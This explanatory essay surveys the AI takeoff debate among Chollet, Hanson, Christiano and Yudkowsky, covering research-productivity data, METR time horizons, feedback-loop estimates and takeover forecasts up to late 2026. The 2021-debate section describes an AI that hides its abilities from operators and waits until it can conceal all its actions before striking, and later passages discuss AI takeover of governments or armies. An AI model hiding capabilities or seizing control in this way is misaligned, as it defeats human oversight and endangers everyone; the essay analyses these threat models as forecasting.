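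In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity without relying on judgements of importance. They divided the annual percentage growth in a measure of technological progress, such as the number of transistors on a chip, by the amount of research that went into it. Thorstad reports that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. For the whole US economy, Bloom and his co-authors found that it halved about every 13 years. Thorstad adds that drug companies obtained more than forty approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s.

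The fall in semiconductor research productivity is strong evidence for Chollet's premise that discoveries get harder, but it doesn't show that progress is linear. Companies kept doubling the capacity of chips about every two years, although keeping up that pace came to require roughly 18 times as much research. Over 43 years, that is about 21 doublings, or an increase of more than two million times. Linear growth, adding the 1971 capacity again every two years, would have produced only about a 22-fold increase.

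Chip capacity doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, which makes b about 5 in the formula above. If each doubling of capacity had also doubled the speed of chip research, bc would have been about 5 and growth would have been explosive, as in Solomonoff's example. Growth was not explosive because faster chips alone don't build factories or train engineers, so c stayed low. AI researchers might raise it.

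Countries can't keep doubling their research workforce every 13 years, and Bloom's result still implies that growth should slow if they stop. Chollet predicted the same in 2012, when he wrote that science would slow down as its resources dwindled. Data on human researchers can't show whether AI can replace the missing ones.

### Choosing a unit

In 2017 Chollet went further and wrote that no complex real-world system grows exponentially. Yudkowsky replied for MIRI that world GDP is an obvious counterexample. He argued that if output has grown exponentially, everything it depends on must have kept up, or people must have found a way around the shortage, noting for example that the economy didn't run out of wheat in 1200.

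GDP is a good counterexample to Chollet's general statement, but it doesn't measure science. Output can grow because there are more workers and machines, even if discoveries come no faster. Yudkowsky himself "broadly" agreed that recent science had been roughly linear. He blamed bureaucracy, and thought people learn and communicate too poorly for their progress to be much evidence of how a machine would improve.

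Chollet's preferred unit, the significance of discoveries, has a different problem, which is that progress can be linear in significance but exponential by another measure. If scientists considered every doubling of computing power equally important, a steady amount of significance per decade would mean exponential growth in computing power. Ord finds the same ambiguity in chess. Programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating, but a fixed gain in Elo multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed factor, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds.

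Recent AI provides another case. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest horizon of public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, up from about an hour in March 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for the leading model in January 2026.

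| Ten-month period | Time horizon | Hours gained | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 to January 2026 | 1 to 5 hours | 4 | 2.3 |
| January to November 2026 | 5 to 27 hours | 22 | 2.4 |

The curve bends sharply upward when plotted in hours but is almost straight when plotted in doublings. It wouldn't support Chollet's picture of a civilization adding about the same amount each decade, though someone who counts doublings could call it linear progress.

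Over a longer period, the doubling time has also shortened. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. Kinniment and colleagues now put it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The exact size of the change depends on the task set. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89.

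The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. One model that Cotra discusses had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The November tasks were also newer and harder than those used for the early figures, so the close match between 2.3 and 2.4 doublings is partly luck.

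A more basic difficulty is that time horizons can't show that intelligence as a whole has grown much faster than linearly, only that some valuable abilities have. Ord compares a time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails. A system that became perfectly reliable at the test's tasks would have an infinite horizon, but it could still be poor at learning from experience or at having new ideas.

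The strength of feedback depends less on the choice of unit. Replacing a measure of knowledge with its square doubles b and halves c, so their product is unchanged. An estimate of the whole loop is therefore more informative about an explosion than the shape of any single curve.

### Estimates of the AI feedback loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to make such an estimate for AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They begin with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Training a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, took 700 times less computing power by 2026. Better algorithms make more capable models, which help find the next improvements. Better algorithms can also directly make further improvements easier or harder to find.

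Progress accelerates without any increase in human labour or computing power if, once all these effects are counted, a 1% gain in efficiency raises the rate of further gains by more than 1%. This is the same threshold as bc = 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarizes how capable a model is. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the actual effect at about 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on reports of how much AI was helping engineers. By these estimates, the feedback loop is too weak to sustain acceleration, but it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger, and they found evidence that it had been strengthening.

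Naam, a technology writer, was more pessimistic. In September 2026 he estimated that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away". He used Cunningham and colleagues' model, in which the speed-up from better AI has to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. He argued that AI developers already need exponentially more resources to keep up their pace, that they may need better AI just to maintain it, and that OpenAI's data show how weak the loop is.

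The model's creators put the shortfall at 1.7-fold, so Naam's much larger gap must reflect less favourable inputs. Both calculations rely on rough data. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the model's creators call their own calibration "very loose" and say the most uncertain link is the extent to which more capable models speed up the discovery of better algorithms. They also considered shortages of data, computing power and experiments that could stop an acceleration from lasting, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

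Naam also differs from Chollet in expecting "incredibly rapid AI progress" by the standards of nearly any other technology. A loop too weak to sustain itself can still add to growth from larger data centres and more researchers. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. Noah Smith, who published the essay, remained agnostic because the argument rests on many assumptions. He also doubted that the dispute mattered much in practice, since he thinks the AI of 2040 will look godlike with or without an explosion.

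The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues for a much stronger loop in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of users increased their spending on internal coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 in one summer. These figures show AI taking on more of the work, but the spending is an input to research. Chollet's complaint about counting papers and patents applies to spending too, because rising use doesn't measure how much faster useful discoveries arrive.

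Patel's argument about AI research is a more direct challenge to Chollet's model. He thinks the field still has many easy discoveries that a persistent system could find by combining ideas from neighbouring areas. His example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He says, drawing on conversations with the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, that people could have invented it two years earlier. If he's right, the first researchers in a field don't reliably make the best discoveries available, and AI could speed up progress by finding what they missed.

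Later in November, Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) answered the objection that AI research is too hard to score for AI to master it. He proposed tests that would apply to many kinds of AI, such as how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also described a study he had commissioned of training sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and artificially generated text. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without being experts in other fields, so Patel expects AI will be able to do it too.

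These are good reasons to think AI can take over more of its own development. Mowshowitz also notes that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. But none of this shows how much faster the next improvement will come. For Naam to be wrong about an explosion, AI's contribution would have to grow faster than the difficulty of the remaining work for several generations of models.

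## Gradual but accelerating: how Hanson and Christiano differ from Chollet

Chollet, Hanson and Christiano all expect AI to advance through the work of many people and companies, not through one machine improving itself alone. But Chollet expected roughly constant progress, whereas Hanson thinks the world economy might eventually double in a matter of weeks, and Christiano expects it to double within a year at some point.

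### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over the last two million years. Three periods of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry, matched the estimates well. Output doubled at a steady pace within each period, and the pace jumped from one period to the next. Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he gave the doubling times as about 250,000 years for hunting and gathering, 900 years for farming and 15 years for industry, or annual growth of about 0.0003%, 0.08% and 4.7%.

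The switch to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the switch to industry about 60 times faster. If another switch followed the same pattern, Hanson wrote, the world economy would soon double every week to every month. Dividing the 15-year doubling time by 250 and by 60 gives a slower range, from about three weeks to three months. The published range fits better with his earlier paper. In the model he preferred there, the doubling time tends towards 6.3 years under industry and is 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in the next growth mode.

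All of these rates are far from linear growth. An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times as large after a year. If it instead added 3% of today's output each year, it would need more than 136,000 years to grow that much.

Hanson expected a cheap substitute for human labour to speed up the whole economy together. He argued that a huge improvement in one part of a complex system usually improves the whole only slightly. Manufacturing, for example, made up less than 10% of US output, so even radically cheaper manufacturing couldn't transform growth. Labour has a wider effect because about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Machines that could do most mental work would affect almost every industry, and companies could produce them much faster than families and schools can raise workers. The cost of these machines would also fall as quickly as the cost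 of computing.

He thought the most likely route was to scan human brains and run copies of them as software. His forecast doesn't require these machines to become smarter than people or to design smarter successors. So even if Chollet is right that better artificial brains would make little difference, growth could still explode because there would be so many ordinary ones.

The historical evidence for another switch is thin, because the series contains only two and most of the output figures come from rough population estimates. Hanson's preferred model also implied that the industrial economy was still speeding up towards its 6.3-year doubling time, but this has not happened. World output doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson was cautious about the forecast. In the abstract of a later version of the paper,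 he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, and on Overcoming Bias he complained that the magazine had made the opening of his article bolder than in his draft.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one with "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year doubling. The four-year doubling has to finish first because if output doubled in a single year, it would also have at least doubled over the four years ending with that year.

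Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Even the four-year doubling, the first stage of Christiano's slow takeoff, would mean growth about six times as fast as 3% a year, which doubles output in about 23 years. Christiano's slow takeoff would be "moderate" in the terms of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where, as AI Impacts notes, Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for one lasting months or years.

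Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one with nearly as large an effect. Competition makes this likely. He reasoned that if a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier half that sum would probably have bought an AI that could transform the world without taking it over, and the profits would have tempted somebody to build it. He thought most technologies had developed this way, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

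Christiano applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, expecting AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. At some point AI might make the whole field of AI research twice as fast. Another doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. This is hyperbolic growth, but he expects it to start at a speed people can recognize.

Christiano also argued that a slow takeoff brings large effects sooner. If superintelligence arrives on the same date in both cases, the world just before it looks fairly ordinary in a fast takeoff but has already been through years of upheaval in a slow one. Yudkowsky objected that the date isn't fixed. He pictured a slow takeoff starting only shortly before a fast one would finish, and reaching superintelligence later. Christiano's point is a useful correction for anyone who takes "slow" to mean "distant", but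 it holds only if both takeoffs end at the same time, which his argument about competition doesn't establish.

### The 2021 debate

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay at length in an online chat. Yudkowsky relied mainly on the gap between chimpanzees and humans, as he had in his reply to Chollet. Chimpanzees have most of our brain machinery, he said, but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. He argued that natural selection had shaped our ancestors' brains for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals, and that a small change to them was enough for nuclear physics. Someone might make a similar discovery in AI, he said, and the systems just before it would have had far less impact.

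Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for the ability to produce technology. Chimpanzees gain little from being slightly better at science, so a simple and very useful change could go undiscovered for millions of years. AI companies make money from useful abilities, so they will look for such changes early. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that sells almost nothing until it remembers to set up a sales department, then sells millions of products overnight. Few companies that care about profit would forget to have a sales department.

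Yudkowsky replied that the human case still proves that small changes in design can produce very broad abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for. That is true, but Christiano needs only to show that competing developers will probably find a weak version of such a change before a strong one, and the human case provides little evidence about that kind of search. He gave a similar explanation of AlphaGo, which Yudkowsky regarded as a sudden jump. Individual programmers had built the best earlier Go programs, and then DeepMind put a large team on the problem. Christiano expected no such easy gains in a field where many companies were already spending heavily.

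Yudkowsky also compared self-improvement to a nuclear reactor. If each neutron produces 0.999 new neutrons on average, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it grows without limit. After 10,000 rounds, the first reactor has less than a ten-thousandth of its original number of neutrons, and the second has about 22,000 times its original number. A slight improvement in AI could likewise push its feedback loop past the threshold for an explosion. The speed of that explosion also depends on how long each round takes. At 1.001, doubling takes about 693 rounds, which would be nearly 58 years if each round of AI improvement lasted a month. Even past the threshold, takeoff is fast only if the rounds are short or the loop is well above the threshold.

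Yudkowsky next objected that early AI might barely affect output even if it were very capable. He said scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, but regulation delays its sale for years. Laws also restrict housing construction, and governments may be slow to approve self-driving cars. He expected world output to stay on its usual path until an AI became powerful enough to ignore the rules, at which point everyone would die.

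Christiano thought this overlooked much of the economy. AI could raise output in factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computers, and he thought it unlikely that every government would block this. But he conceded that a fast takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds, because the unused ability would have built up in the meantime and its effects would arrive all at once.

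A capable AI could produce the same pattern by hiding what it can do. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to conceal only 95% of its actions from its operators would wait, but might strike once it could conceal all of them. A small gain in ability would then cause an enormous change in behaviour. Christiano's general answer was that if some system could take off in a day, an earlier one could have taken off in a month, and would have done so first. This is a good answer about what AI can do, but it is weaker about what AI chooses to reveal, because an AI waiting for the right moment would neither add its full abilities to the economy nor take off as soon as it could.

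Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a bet. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year "before doom", and Yudkowsky thought this would be hard to achieve. But if Yudkowsky was right, he could not collect until the world had ended. Christiano argued for a slow takeoff but still gave a fast one a chance of about one third, according to Astral Codex Ten.

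### Whether output measures takeoff

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, objected to using world output at all. He argued that the most important moment is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to prevent a disaster from AI. An AI might gain control of a government or an army before companies had built the factories and products that speed up the economy. A country might also keep its best AI for itself, so that it had little effect on the output figures. Kokotajlo thought the point of no return would probably come first, but allowed that it might come years after growth had accelerated.

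Kokotajlo used European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, but world output didn't grow much faster until the nineteenth century. The example is less clear for the conquering countries themselves. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700, so an observer in London would have had more warning than someone looking only at world totals. He accepted that output in the leading countries would be a better measure, but still thought it could lag behind the events that mattered.

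Output can also jump when the underlying technology doesn't. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else, and points out that the AI part may be too small to notice until shortly before it takes over. Suppose the AI part starts at 1% of output and grows at a constant rate, tenfold each year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output rises by 12% in the first year, 83% in the second and 440% in the third. By Christiano's definition this is a fast takeoff, because the first one-year doubling begins when output is only about a quarter higher than it was four years before. If the AI part instead grew at a constant rate of doubling each year, total growth would climb from 4% to 53% over eight years, and people would have much longer to react.

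These disagreements leave four quite different futures:

| | Where improvement happens | Shape of growth | Sudden jumps | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Civilization as a whole | Linear | None of importance | Decades or longer |
| Hanson | The world economy | Exponential, with rare switches to a much faster rate | Large in the growth rate, small in any one project's lead | A few years once growth visibly departs from its trend |
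| Christiano | Many competing developers | Hyperbolic | Usually small | Several years in a slow takeoff, far less in a fast one |
| Yudkowsky | One AI system | Ordinary output growth, then an abrupt break | Very large | Possibly none |

A slow takeoff gives researchers time to test safety methods on weaker systems and governments some time to respond, although competition makes events harder to control. In a fast takeoff, the methods have to work on the first attempt. Even several years is not long for researchers or governments. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Davidson considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer for this.

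### Where matters stood in late 2026

AI's abilities have grown quickly since the 2021 debate, but world output has not. Chollet can explain this with bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) makes the same case for the economy as a whole. Software accounts for only about 2% of the US economy, so even free and unlimited software would leave most other costs in place. Hanson reasoned in the same way about manufacturing, but made an exception for human labour. He could also say that a new growth mode has to start small and may grow inside the old economy for a long time before it changes total output.

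Ordinary economic growth does little to decide between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano can say that AI has not yet replaced enough labour to raise growth to 10%, and Yudkowsky expected output to look normal until the end. Progress in AI itself is better evidence. METR's time horizons have doubled fairly regularly, which is closer to Christiano's picture than to a sudden leap. Christiano also predicted in 2021 that coding assistants would start out almost useless and improve step by step until they greatly sped up programming. They now write most of the code at many software companies. Yudkowsky had said that neither stagnation nor rapid advance in these tools would surprise him much, so their progress supports Christiano more than it counts against Yudkowsky, and it can't rule out a later threshold.

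Christiano has meanwhile become much more alarmed. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military.

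A week later he gave more specific odds. Patel's podcast page *Paul Christiano* (2026) summarizes his view as a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government arrives within a year if nobody slows down. He put the chance of an actual takeover in that year at about 10%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). The takeover estimate can be lower because an AI might have the power to take over but not use it, and because developers might slow down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives his three-year estimate as close to 50% if AI companies fail to act.

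A takeover that soon would leave little time for the slow takeoff he defined in 2018. The world economy would have to start growing by about 25% a year almost immediately to complete a four-year doubling of output by November 2029. Christiano now thinks that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could become too capable for people to control. Such an AI wouldn't need years of adoption across the economy first. Its abilities might still improve step by step, as he has always expected, but people would get no warning from the growth figures.

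Forecasters disagree widely about how soon an intelligence explosion might come. Kokotajlo puts the chance of one before 2029, little more than two years away, at more than 50%, while the AI researcher Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%. Both consider it more likely than Chollet did, since he argued that it would not happen at all.
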